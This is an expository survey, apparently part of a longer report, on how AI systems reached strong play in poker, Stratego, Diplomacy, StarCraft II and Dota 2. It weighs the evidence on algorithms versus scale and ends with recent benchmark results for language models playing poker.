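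In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professional heads-up specialists, who were competing for shares of $200,000. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, or about 17,600 in all, and beat each of the four individually. It also made aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot), which according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026) were not part of top-level play at the time.

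### Depth-limited search and Pluribus

Libratus was expensive. It could only solve subgames by working through to the end of the hand, which took too long in the early rounds, so it needed a very detailed blueprint for those. Computing it took millions of core hours, according to Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. (A core hour is one processor core running for an hour.)

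Brown and colleagues found a way to stop the search early, as chess programs do. Where the search stops, the opponent chooses among several ways of playing the rest of the hand, such as folding more often or raising more often. The opponent must make the same choice in all positions they can't tell apart. In the rock-paper-scissors example, always playing rock would no longer look safe, because the opponent could switch to paper. The team proved that with enough choices, the search finds part of an equilibrium for the whole game. In practice, ten or fewer were enough for strong play.

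The poker program Modicum used 700 core hours of computation and ran on typical laptop hardware. It beat Baby Tartanian8, which had used about 2 million core hours, by 6 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 5. A version of Modicum that gave each position a single value, as in chess, lost by 10, with a margin of error of 8. These results are good evidence for the new search method, though Modicum was probably weaker than Libratus.

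Pluribus (2019) extended the method to six players, the most common form of the game. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown called this poker's "final milestone". Computing Pluribus's blueprint took 12,400 core hours, or eight days on one server, and would have cost about $144 in the cloud. Pluribus played on two processors, whereas AlphaGo had used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips against the Go champion Lee Sedol. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) estimates that depth-limited search probably cut the computation and memory required by a factor of at least 100,000.

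At each decision, Pluribus calculated what it would do with every hand it could be holding before acting on its actual hand. This kept its bets from revealing its cards.

Thirteen professionals, each with over $1 million in winnings, played Pluribus five at a time for 10,000 hands. Pluribus won by 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, which won by 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. The first margin is slightly less than two standard errors from zero, even after a statistical correction that removed much of the luck, so the evidence is weaker than for Libratus. But Pluribus won in both experiments and was probably the better player.

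### Why the guarantee weakens with more players

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy can lose. Brown and Sandholm give the example of lemonade sellers who each pick a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each seller chooses their spot from a different equilibrium, they will probably not be evenly spaced. In two-player zero-sum games, by contrast, combining any equilibrium strategy for one player with any equilibrium strategy for the other always gives an equilibrium.

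CFR is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm that always finds one. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up equilibrium as the goal for Pluribus and tried to beat strong humans instead. Poker's rule against players working together probably helped.

### Stratego: far more hidden information

Poker programs could consider every hand because a player's two cards have only 1,326 possible combinations. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

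*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) described DeepNash, a DeepMind program that used no search. It was a neural network that learned only from self-play. In hidden-information games, ordinary self-play tends to cycle through strategies, as when a player moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. DeepNash's training method prevented this by penalising each player for departing from a reference strategy, so that learning settled on one strategy. That strategy became the new reference, and the process repeated. In theory, this sequence leads to an equilibrium of the original game.

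DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games of Stratego on the Gravon website in April 2022, which put it third among the site's players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that top humans were still better. Their program, Ataraxos, then beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, even though only Niemeijer could adapt between games.

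Ataraxos made search work by training a second network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it generated likely arrangements, played out its options against them, and adjusted its strategy slightly towards the moves that did best. During training, it made large changes to its strategy early and smaller ones later, which kept self-play stable. Training cost a few thousand dollars, and the main run used about 1/500 of DeepNash's compute and 1/30 as many games. Some of the compute saving came from a faster simulator, but the much smaller number of games indicates a better learning method.

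Hidden information doesn't always require such special methods. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used fairly standard self-play on a real-time strategy game. After a week of training on four graphics chips, their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Diplomacy: talk and alliances

In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate privately, make promises they may break, and then all move at once. A program that learned only by playing itself might develop sound tactics that fit badly with what human allies expect.

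Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a separate planning system and trained on records of human Diplomacy games. It reached human-level play, according to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025). For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, totalling over 200 hours of human play, and analysed the messages. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans but was poor at deceiving and persuading them, and they found that it won through strategy more than conversation. Its victories are therefore good evidence that machines can plan among several players, but much weaker evidence that they can negotiate.

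### A new algorithm at modest compute

Hidden information was a roadblock in the strict sense for the look-ahead search used in chess. That search fails in rock-paper-scissors even with perfectly accurate position values, so a faster computer wouldn't have helped. CFR, safe subgame solving and depth-limited search removed the obstacle by changing what the program calculates. Libratus still needed a lot of computing power, but two years later Pluribus played a harder form of poker with less than a hundredth of the core hours.

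The poker wins only partly fit Sutton's argument for general methods that use ever more computation. The winning programs relied on search and self-play, with very little human knowledge of poker, but the decisive advances were new algorithms.

The poker results are also weak evidence about the limits of deep learning, because Libratus and Pluribus stored their strategies in tables, not neural networks. Stratego is better evidence, because neural networks succeeded at it after researchers changed how self-play worked.

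All these methods need enormous numbers of practice games, and CFR also needs exact rules to work out what other actions would have earned. So Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to be practical for problems that have fast, accurate simulators. A business negotiation has hidden information too, but nobody has a simulator that reliably predicts how the other side will respond.

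## How did AlphaStar reach the top league of StarCraft II?

A video game is its own simulator, so researchers can generate as much practice as they can pay for. StarCraft II is a real-time science-fiction strategy game in which two players gather resources, put up buildings, train armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and require different strategies. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league, with all three races.

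### Why StarCraft was a "grand challenge"

Researchers had come to regard StarCraft as a "grand challenge" for AI, according to *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January post announcing the program. One reason was hidden information, since players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings and have to send scouts to learn what the opponent is doing.

Another obstacle was the number of choices. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that there are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, because an action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. Two steps in a row therefore allow about 10⁵² combinations, far more than the roughly 10³² lines of play in 14 moves of Go.

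The consequences of a decision also arrive late. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, so a poor choice of building in the second minute may not lose the game until the tenth. No strategy is best against every other strategy, because army A can beat army B, and B can beat army C, while C beats A.

During play, AlphaStar's neural network chooses each action directly from what it has seen so far, without searching ahead. Looking ahead was little help in StarCraft because nobody could list every base and army that an opponent might be building out of sight, let alone work out the next ten minutes for each. Poker programs, by contrast, could consider every hand the opponent might hold.

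Before AlphaStar, no program had beaten even a strong amateur, although the best ones issued tens of thousands of actions per minute or watched the whole map at once.

### The network

AlphaStar's network turns what it can see into an action in four stages:

1. It reads a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with details such as their health and position. Self-attention, a mechanism that language models also use, updates the description of each unit with information about the other units that matter to it.
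2. It reads an overview map. "Scatter connections" add the information about each unit at the place on the map where that unit stands.
3. It combines this with its memory, a component called an LSTM (long short-term memory) that carries information from one step to the next. The network can therefore take account of an enemy army that has moved out of sight.
4. It builds the action piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before. It picks a type of action, such as "attack", then how long to wait before acting again, then which units should act, then the target.

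A player with 50 units could select about 10¹⁵ different groups of them, too many for the network to have a separate output for each. A pointer network solves this by picking units from a list one at a time.

These design choices made a large difference. Vinyals and colleagues trained several versions by imitation alone and played them against Elite, one of the game's built-in computer opponents. The basic version won 0% of its games. The win rate rose to 7% when the network could choose its own delays, then to 36% with the pointer network, 71% with self-attention and 87% with scatter connections. The full network has 139 million parameters, about a five-hundredth as many as Chinchilla.

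### Learning from people, then from winning

The team first trained the network to predict what people did in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. For each game, the network also received a summary of the player's strategy, called z. It listed the first 20 units and buildings in the order the player built them, and everything the player had built during the game. The team could later use z to make the network try a particular strategy.

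After more training on 16,000 games won by very strong players, the network had an average rating of 3,699 on Battle.net, the game's official online service. That put it above 84% of human players before it had learned anything from winning or losing.

The network then trained by reinforcement learning, playing full games for a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because a single action rarely decides a game, the team also trained a value function to estimate the likely result from each moment. If the outlook after an action was better than the estimate, training made that action more likely.

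During training, AlphaStar's value function could see the opponent's hidden units. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this extra information won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. Seeing the hidden units in training therefore helped AlphaStar learn to play without seeing them. This kind of information is easy to provide in a simulator but rarely available outside one.

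Reinforcement learning can only reward what the network tries, which makes new strategies hard to find. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use aircraft badly when it first builds them and lose more often, so training will steer it back to ground units. It would have to take thousands of correct steps in a row by chance to discover that aircraft can win.

The team therefore kept human play in the training throughout. The agents paid a penalty whenever their action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network, and the main agents sometimes earned extra reward for following a z taken from a human game. In simplified form, training maximised

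result of the game + reward for following z − λ × distance from the imitation network

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their games on Battle.net, the agents received no z and chose their own strategies.

### The league

Self-play can cycle in StarCraft, as it does in Stratego and rock-paper-scissors, so that a program keeps beating its latest version without improving. One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which a program plays against all its past versions equally often. In two-player zero-sum games, this approaches a Nash equilibrium. But it was not enough to produce strong StarCraft players, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October post that announced the Grandmaster result.

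Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against 99 past opponents but only 10% against one other. Its average win rate is about 94%, and fixing the weakness completely would add less than one percentage point. If it plays all its opponents equally often, only 1% of its practice games are against the one that usually beats it.

AlphaStar's matchmaking favoured difficult opponents. The probability of playing opponent B was

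P(B) = (1 − w_B)ᵖ / Σ_C (1 − w_C)ᵖ

Here w_B is the fraction of games the agent wins against B, the sum covers all possible opponents C, and p sets how strongly the system favours the hard ones. With p = 2, the troublesome opponent in the example gets 77% of the games.

That only helps once someone has found the weakness. The team therefore trained three kinds of agent, all starting from the imitation network:

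- **Three main agents**, one for each race, learned to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on past players from the whole league, and 15% on old main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
- **Three main exploiters** played only against the main agents. When one beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network.
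- **Six league exploiters** looked for strategies that would beat every player in the league. The system sometimes reset these too.

An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player. If a main agent stops preparing for air attacks, an exploiter can learn one air attack that beats it, even if any prepared opponent would defeat that attack easily. The system then saves a frozen copy of the exploiter in the league. When the main agent starts losing to this copy, the matchmaking pairs them often, and the main agent learns a defence. If it later forgets the defence, it loses again and the matchmaking brings the air attack back. This breaks the cycle because a main agent that switches from rock to paper still has to play against scissors.

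Afterwards, Vinyals and colleagues looked for cycles of three saved players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter and only around 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones. The main agents also improved against a group of agents that used particular human strategies and never took part in the league, so they had not merely memorised answers to the exploiters.

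The league trained for 44 days, with each of its 12 agents using 32 of Google's TPUs (chips designed for neural networks). By the end, the league held almost 900 saved players.

### The results on Battle.net

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net's European server under anonymous accounts. Its opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know when they were facing the program. AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map as people do, and it could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The final version played 30 games with each race.

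The last column of the table gives each agent's expected chance of winning a game against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who worked with the team and had a rating of 6,336. These chances come from Battle.net's formula for predicting results.

| Race | Rating | Games won | Ranked players below it | Chance against Wünsch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 99.93% | 46% |
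| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 99.86% | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 99.76% | 19% |

On average, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the server's roughly 90,000 active players. It had already reached the top 0.5% after 27 days of league training. But even ranking above 99.93% of players leaves about 60 people ahead, and the formula makes Wünsch the favourite against all three agents. The subtitle of Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* says AlphaStar beat "all but the very best humans", which is about right. In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts had asked experts about a program that could beat the top players at least half the time using only video of the screen. AlphaStar instead received lists of units and map data, and these games didn't show that it could beat the best players.

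### Which parts mattered

The team also ran ablations, experiments that add or remove one component at a time. These used only Protoss against Protoss on one map, with far less training than the full league. The scores are Elo ratings, in which a larger gap means that the stronger side wins more often. The game's built-in Very Easy opponent scored 418 and its Elite opponent scored 603.

| Use of human data | Elo |
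| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies (z) as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar was much worse than the Very Easy opponent. Human games also remained important after the initial imitation training. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the imitation network when nothing kept it close to human play, and the penalty and z together added another 520.

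This is good evidence that AlphaStar needed human games at that amount of training, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning always would. The ablations stopped at 10 billion steps, while each agent in the full league processed about 190 billion at the reported speed of 50,000 steps per second. The team did not report a run of that length without human data.

The next table compares leagues with and without exploiters. The last column measures how well each league as a whole performs against the others when each side picks its best mix of players.

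| Agents in the league | Elo of the main agents | Performance of the whole league |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Exploiters improved the main agents and made the league much harder to exploit. Mixing self-play with games against difficult past opponents had a similar effect. The mix raised Elo only slightly, from 1,519 with pure self-play to 1,540. But the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged 71% with the mix, compared with 46% with pure self-play. A program can therefore have a high Elo rating even if it has forgotten how to beat an old strategy.

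AlphaStar used a lot of computing power, but in these comparisons new methods produced large gains with roughly the same amount of training. The methods also depended on the game. Imitation learning needs a large collection of expert play, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they used their knowledge of StarCraft to decide what z should contain.

### Was it just faster?

An early version of AlphaStar had beaten two professionals in December 2018, and DeepMind announced the results the following month. It won 5–0 against Wünsch, who normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss, and 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten or so strongest Protoss players. The program could see everything its units could see across the whole map without moving a camera.

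DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, while Komincz averaged 390. But these averages don't show when the actions happened or whether they were useful.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, reviewed the recordings in five-second intervals. In the second game, Komincz was fastest near the start, when he was switching between groups of workers and buildings without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in battle, when every action mattered. In each of its five wins over Komincz, AlphaStar reached almost 500 actions per minute or more during combat. Professionals in other matches usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450.

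He concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, though he had to judge by eye which actions belonged to a battle. Komincz later beat a version that had to use a camera, but that doesn't settle the question either, because this version had trained for only seven days and Komincz had found a flaw to exploit.

The objection is much weaker against the version that reached Grandmaster. Its average rate of effective actions was slightly higher than its opponents', but its peak rates were lower. In the ablations, halving its speed limit lowered its rating by only 4 Elo points, while removing the limit lowered it by 148. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents learn to control units precisely instead of learning varied strategies.

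### Scouting, buildings and repeated play

People who studied AlphaStar's games found mistakes that strong human players almost never make. In recordings of suspected AlphaStar games from the summer of 2019, Korzekwa saw it block itself into its own base, crowd its units into a dangerous bottleneck and stick with a failing plan.

*AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a game in which AlphaStar trapped its new units behind its own factories. Terran factories can lift off the ground, but AlphaStar destroyed one instead and began rebuilding it in the same place before the units could get out. A commenter traced this game to the version from the middle of training, so it is weaker evidence about the final version, although the two had fairly similar ratings.

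According to the post, AlphaStar also rarely changed its strategy after seeing what the opponent was building. Its developers later showed examples of it scouting for particular enemy buildings, but they agreed that scouting was one of its weaker skills.

The post also argues that AlphaStar's Zerg agents relied on early attacks, so its Terran and Protoss agents had never practised against a Zerg player who builds for a long game, and did worse against human Zerg players as a result. The Battle.net results offer little support for the claim that they did worse. The Protoss agent won 10 of 12 games against Zerg, with an estimated rating in those games slightly above its overall rating. The Terran agent won 10 of 15, with a rating slightly below its overall one. These samples are too small to rule out a modest weakness.

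A human who plays the same opponent repeatedly can look for such weaknesses and exploit them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the Battle.net tests didn't measure this, because AlphaStar's opponents didn't know who they were playing.

Digital Trends reported that people were trying to beat AlphaStar at BlizzCon, the game company's convention, in November 2019. According to spectators' accounts online, AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, 4–1, though he couldn't use his own equipment or keyboard settings. Another player reportedly beat AlphaStar 7–3 under similar conditions and seemed to have worked out its habits by the end.

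Neither score by itself is strong evidence that the winner was the better player. Between two equal players, a given player would win at least seven games out of ten about 17% of the time, and at least four out of five about 19% of the time. Together, the scores suggest that AlphaStar could compete with the very best players for a few games, but apparently nobody had established how it would do over a hundred.

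### Did AlphaStar lack causal reasoning?

The LessWrong post accepts that AlphaStar was a major advance for reinforcement learning. The network learned useful concepts, such as "stay out of the range of this unit", in an enormous space of possible actions. But the post argues that this was not progress towards AGI, because AlphaStar could not reason about causes.

According to the post, AlphaStar learned to deal with counter-strategies through training, not by thinking, as a person might, "If I do X, they could do Y, so I'd better do something else." Some agents in the league did X until others learned Y, and then training replaced X with something that survived Y. The result can look like foresight, but only for strategies that came up in training. Covering as many strategies as people consider would take more compute than even DeepMind could afford.

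The post's main evidence is building placement. One building in a slightly wrong place rarely matters, but the whole layout can decide a battle. Reinforcement learning therefore gets little information about each placement, while a person can see what a wall is for and work out where its parts should go. A commenter described a Terran game that fits this explanation. AlphaStar had built supply depots at the entrance to its base and raised them when the enemy attacked, as human players do to form a wall. But it had left a gap, and it raised the depots after the enemy had run through.

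Other commenters questioned what "genuine causal reasoning" meant. One pointed out that the network inside DeepMind's Go program plays at a professional level even with its search switched off, including in positions absent from its training. That takes more than a list of memorised replies, whether or not it counts as reasoning. The commenter argued that causal reasoning is just another type of computation, which a network could eventually learn through training as it learns others. AlphaStar's network was small, and matching people might require a far larger one, perhaps with a trillion parameters or more.

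The post's author replied that the Go network had learned from games played with a hand-written search procedure. StarCraft has no practical equivalent, because it has too many possible actions and too much hidden information. The commenter thought search mainly made learning faster, perhaps by a factor of ten, and that self-play could reach similar results without it.

This narrowed the disagreement considerably. The post had said that known forms of reinforcement learning could never produce genuine causal reasoning, but it also allowed that they could, at great expense, produce an agent that behaved exactly as if it reasoned causally. If a roadblock is a limit on what a system can do, the post was describing a practical difficulty rather than a strict roadblock. Both sides agreed that AlphaStar's methods would be very expensive, but they disagreed about whether a larger network and more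 imitation of people would be enough or a new design would be needed.

AlphaStar's mistakes are consistent with both views. A program would leave gaps in its walls whether it lacked the ability to reason about them or had not yet trained enough to learn how. A larger network with much more training would have been a fairer test, but David Silver, one of the project's leaders, said that DeepMind "may rest at this point".

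Before the final results came out, Korzekwa had concluded more cautiously that either AI could now plan over long periods and balance competing priorities, or StarCraft II only seemed to require those abilities and did not, at least not at a high level. The second possibility would match chess, where Deep Blue won without abilities the game had seemed to require.

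## What did OpenAI Five show about scale, and what has game-playing AI done since?

While DeepMind worked on StarCraft, OpenAI built a program for Dota 2, a game in which a plan can take most of an hour to pay off. OpenAI (2018) wrote that reinforcement learning researchers, including its own, had generally expected such long time horizons to need fundamental advances, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. A hierarchical system learns multi-step routines, such as "go and attack that tower", and chooses among those routines instead of single actions. Russell similarly considered planning at many levels the most important ability that AI as a whole still lacked.

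The program, OpenAI Five, had no such hierarchy. After it beat the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI said it had picked Dota because the game seemed out of reach of existing methods, but that the fundamental improvement needed turned out to be scale. OpenAI's researchers had believed in this roadblock themselves, and researchers rarely withdraw such a claim so plainly.

### How OpenAI Five learned

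Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing enemies and spend the gold on items that make them stronger. As in StarCraft, players see only what is near their own units and buildings.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the final system. A game runs at 30 frames per second for about 45 minutes, and the program acted on every fourth frame, so a game took about 20,000 steps. At each step, a hero received about 16,000 values describing the game and had an average of 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero.

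Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. The network had about 159 million parameters, slightly more than AlphaStar's, and 84% of them belonged to an LSTM, the type of memory AlphaStar also used. It trained as follows:

1. Tens of thousands of processors ran games of self-play. The newest version played itself in 80% of the games and older versions in 20%, so that it would not forget how to beat old strategies.
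2. As with AlphaStar, training made an action more likely if it led to more reward than the value function had estimated, and less likely if it led to less.
3. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method published in 2017, kept each change small. Once an action had become about 20% more likely than when the program played the game, PPO gave no further benefit for making it likelier still.

At the peak, each update used 2.9 million steps of play. By the match against the champions, the updates had taken 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so the total was about 6.7 × 10²² operations, or a ninth of what it took to train Chinchilla. That total excludes the compute used to play the games, and the updates accounted for only about 30% of spending on compute.

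The program got points for more than winning. Each hero got 5 points for a win, 6 for destroying an enemy barracks and 0.6 for earning 100 gold, and lost 1 for dying. The system then subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, so that nothing could benefit both sides. Early in training, each hero mostly received its own reward. A setting called "team spirit" gradually replaced this with the team's average, which made it worthwhile for a hero to sacrifice itself.

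The team chose these rewards from its knowledge of Dota, and they mattered. In an earlier one-on-one experiment, a program rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and reached a semi-professional level, well below that of the best version.

OpenAI Five started from random play and, unlike AlphaStar, never imitated human games. Its hand-made rewards probably provided some of the help that AlphaStar got from human games, by giving useful feedback within seconds instead of at the end of a game.

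Training lasted ten months, during which the game's publisher changed the rules and the team kept adding inputs and actions. Starting again each time would have been too expensive, so the team developed a way to modify the trained network, which it called surgery. When it added a new input, for example, it set the connections from that input to zero. The network then behaved exactly as before, and further training could strengthen the useful connections. The team did this more than 20 times.

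### How far ahead the rewards reached

Reinforcement learning usually counts a reward for less the later it arrives. If γ is the discount factor, a reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. Berner and colleagues convert this into game time with the formula

H = T / (1 − γ)

where H is the horizon and T is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. By the end of training γ was 1 − 1/6,300, or about 0.99984, which makes the horizon 6,300 steps, or 14 minutes. A reward 14 minutes away counted for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 45 minutes away for 4%.

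A reward lost half its weight for every 9.7 minutes of delay. In the paper that introduced PPO, the longest half-life was half a second.

Long horizons are hard to learn from because the rewards that follow any one action also depend on thousands of later actions by ten heroes. Averaging over millions of steps reduces this noise, which is probably a large part of why scale worked where researchers had expected to need hierarchy.

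To test whether the long horizon helped, Berner and colleagues took a skilled version trained with a three-minute horizon and trained it further with longer ones. Win rates rose with the horizon up to the longest they tried, about 12 minutes, though the gains shrank.

This worked even though each update traced errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, because training adjusted the value function's estimate at each moment using its estimate a little later. Over many updates, the value of destroying a tower spread back to the moves that had prepared the attack.

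### Results against people

OpenAI Five lost its matches at The International, Dota's world championship, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

Two games are too few to show much about whether OpenAI Five had exploitable weaknesses, so from 18 to 21 April OpenAI let anyone play against it online. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some right after choosing heroes. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. Some of the 29 teams must have won more than once, which suggests that they may have found weaknesses they could use again, though very few teams managed this in the four days.

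Speed is a weaker objection to OpenAI Five than to the first version of AlphaStar. OpenAI Five reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, and people typically take about 250 to react to something they see. It did have the advantage of receiving all the visible game data at every step, while a person has to click around the map and through menus to find it.

The larger limitation is that the match used a restricted version of Dota. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five supported only 17, and the rules excluded several items that let a player control extra units. There are about 4.9 million ways to pick two teams of five from 17 heroes and about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways from 117, over four billion times as many.

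A network wouldn't have to practise every line-up, and OpenAI saw little slowdown when it went from 5 heroes to 18. It then trained with up to 25 for several weeks. The system's play with the new heroes reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players, but did not reach professional level in time. OpenAI thought more training, a larger network or better matchmaking might solve this, but it retired the program without finding out.

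The small hero pool may also have helped OpenAI Five before play began, because OG was used to choosing from a far larger one. OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning the first game rose from 53% to 65% after OG picked a hero.

Hand-written rules also controlled some decisions, including which items to buy and which abilities to improve. These are important strategic choices in Dota, so part of the program's long-range planning came from people. Berner and colleagues thought the program could eventually have done better without the rules.

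### Was it really scale?

OpenAI attributed OpenAI Five's improvement between August 2018 and April 2019 to eight times more training compute. The April version won 99.9% of its games against the August one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, however. The team had enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters, which counts as scale, but had also given it new information and new actions.

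A second training run, called Rerun, is better evidence. The team trained a new network from random play with the final design, so the rules and inputs stayed the same. After two months, it was beating the final OpenAI Five more than 98% of the time, and it was still improving when the team stopped training.

Rerun also used only about 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the original compute. Much of the original compute therefore went to working out the design along the way, and perhaps to the surgeries, which seem to have limited how well the old network could play. Rerun reached its level of play with a horizon of six minutes, so 14 minutes can't have been essential.

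Scaling up also took more than buying chips. In small experiments early in training, an eightfold larger batch made learning only about 2.5 times faster. Training on the same data two or three times halved the speed of learning, and using data only a few minutes out of date slowed it considerably. OpenAI said that most of its research effort went into achieving and using the scale.

The system also needed some help with exploration. An early version for one-against-one games beat other programs but struggled against people until the team randomised the health, speed and other properties of the units during training. In the full game, the team randomly assigned heroes to parts of the map at the start of each practice game and penalised them for leaving. These additions were modest, but they relied on human knowledge of the game.

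OpenAI Five still disproved the claim that games this long strictly require hierarchical reinforcement learning. It beat the best team in the world at a version of Dota that lasted tens of minutes, using no hierarchy and a learning algorithm that existed before the project's main training run.

Hierarchy might still have let OpenAI Five learn from much less practice. It played for about 45,000 years of game time, whereas a person who has played for 10,000 hours has a little over one year of practice. OpenAI acknowledged that so much experience can be impractical to get outside a game or simulation, and it named reducing the amount as a next challenge.

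### Plans in the network's memory

OpenAI Five might have won without planning, by reacting well to its immediate situation. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans in the LSTM's memory, one of the few places where the network could keep an intention from one step to the next. They trained small additional networks to predict later events from this memory, such as which enemy building a hero would help destroy.

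The predictions often came true 30 to 90 seconds later. In the first game against OG, the predictions included an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was close to completing it. In the second, they included an attack on a tower in the enemy base until an enemy hero arrived to defend. Later in training, the predictions reached further ahead.

This is decent evidence that the network's memory contained information about the future, but weaker evidence of planning. The same method also predicted which of OpenAI Five's own buildings the enemy would destroy, and those predictions can't have been OpenAI Five's plans. Experienced spectators can often predict where the next attack will come too, though they don't decide it. A stronger test would be to alter the part of the memory that seems to hold the plan and see whether the heroes go somewhere else.

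Even if these were plans, they covered about a minute and a half. The 14-minute horizon describes which rewards counted in training and doesn't mean that the program planned that far ahead.

### From one game to many

OpenAI Five could not play chess, or any Dota hero beyond the 17 it had trained on, without further training. AlphaStar and the poker programs were just as specialised. Since then, some researchers have tried to train one system on many games.

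In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate players' actions, which they extracted automatically from 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On games outside the training set, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of a network trained from scratch. So practice at some games does help with others, which is a version of the transfer that Marcus said deep learning lacked. This is still a head start rather than mastery, since a relative gain of 52% would raise a 40% success rate only to about 61%.

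The other approach is to take a general-purpose language model, which nobody trained specifically for the game, and ask it to play.

### Language models at poker

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested language models over 5,000 hands each of heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a specialist program that combines equilibrium-finding with neural networks and is stronger than any human. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) later used the same opponent to test whether written advice would help.

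The table gives results in big blinds per 100 hands, corrected for luck. Libratus beat its professional opponents by 14.7 on this scale. The table includes Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker competition in 2018, for comparison.

| Player | On its own | With expert advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Slumbot | −19.4 | not tested |
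| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |

Every model lost, but newer models lost far less. GPT-4, which did worse than a program that always folds (−64.6), came out less than three years before GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 seems to lose less than Slumbot even without advice, although their margins of error just overlap. These models got this far without training on millions of hands of self-play. The tests predate GPT-6, so the best models may do better now.

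Some of the mistakes are basic. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Claude Opus 4.6 once held three fours and described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair.

The models also have the weakness that defeated chess-style search. Provost and colleagues found that the models base their play on the hand they hold and don't seem to account for how they would play the other hands they could have held. GPT-5.3, for example, re-raised before the shared cards were dealt only when it held one of the very best hands. GTO Wizard AI doesn't exploit this because it doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the scores in the table may overstate the models' skill. An expert who studied their habits might beat them by more than GTO Wizard AI did.

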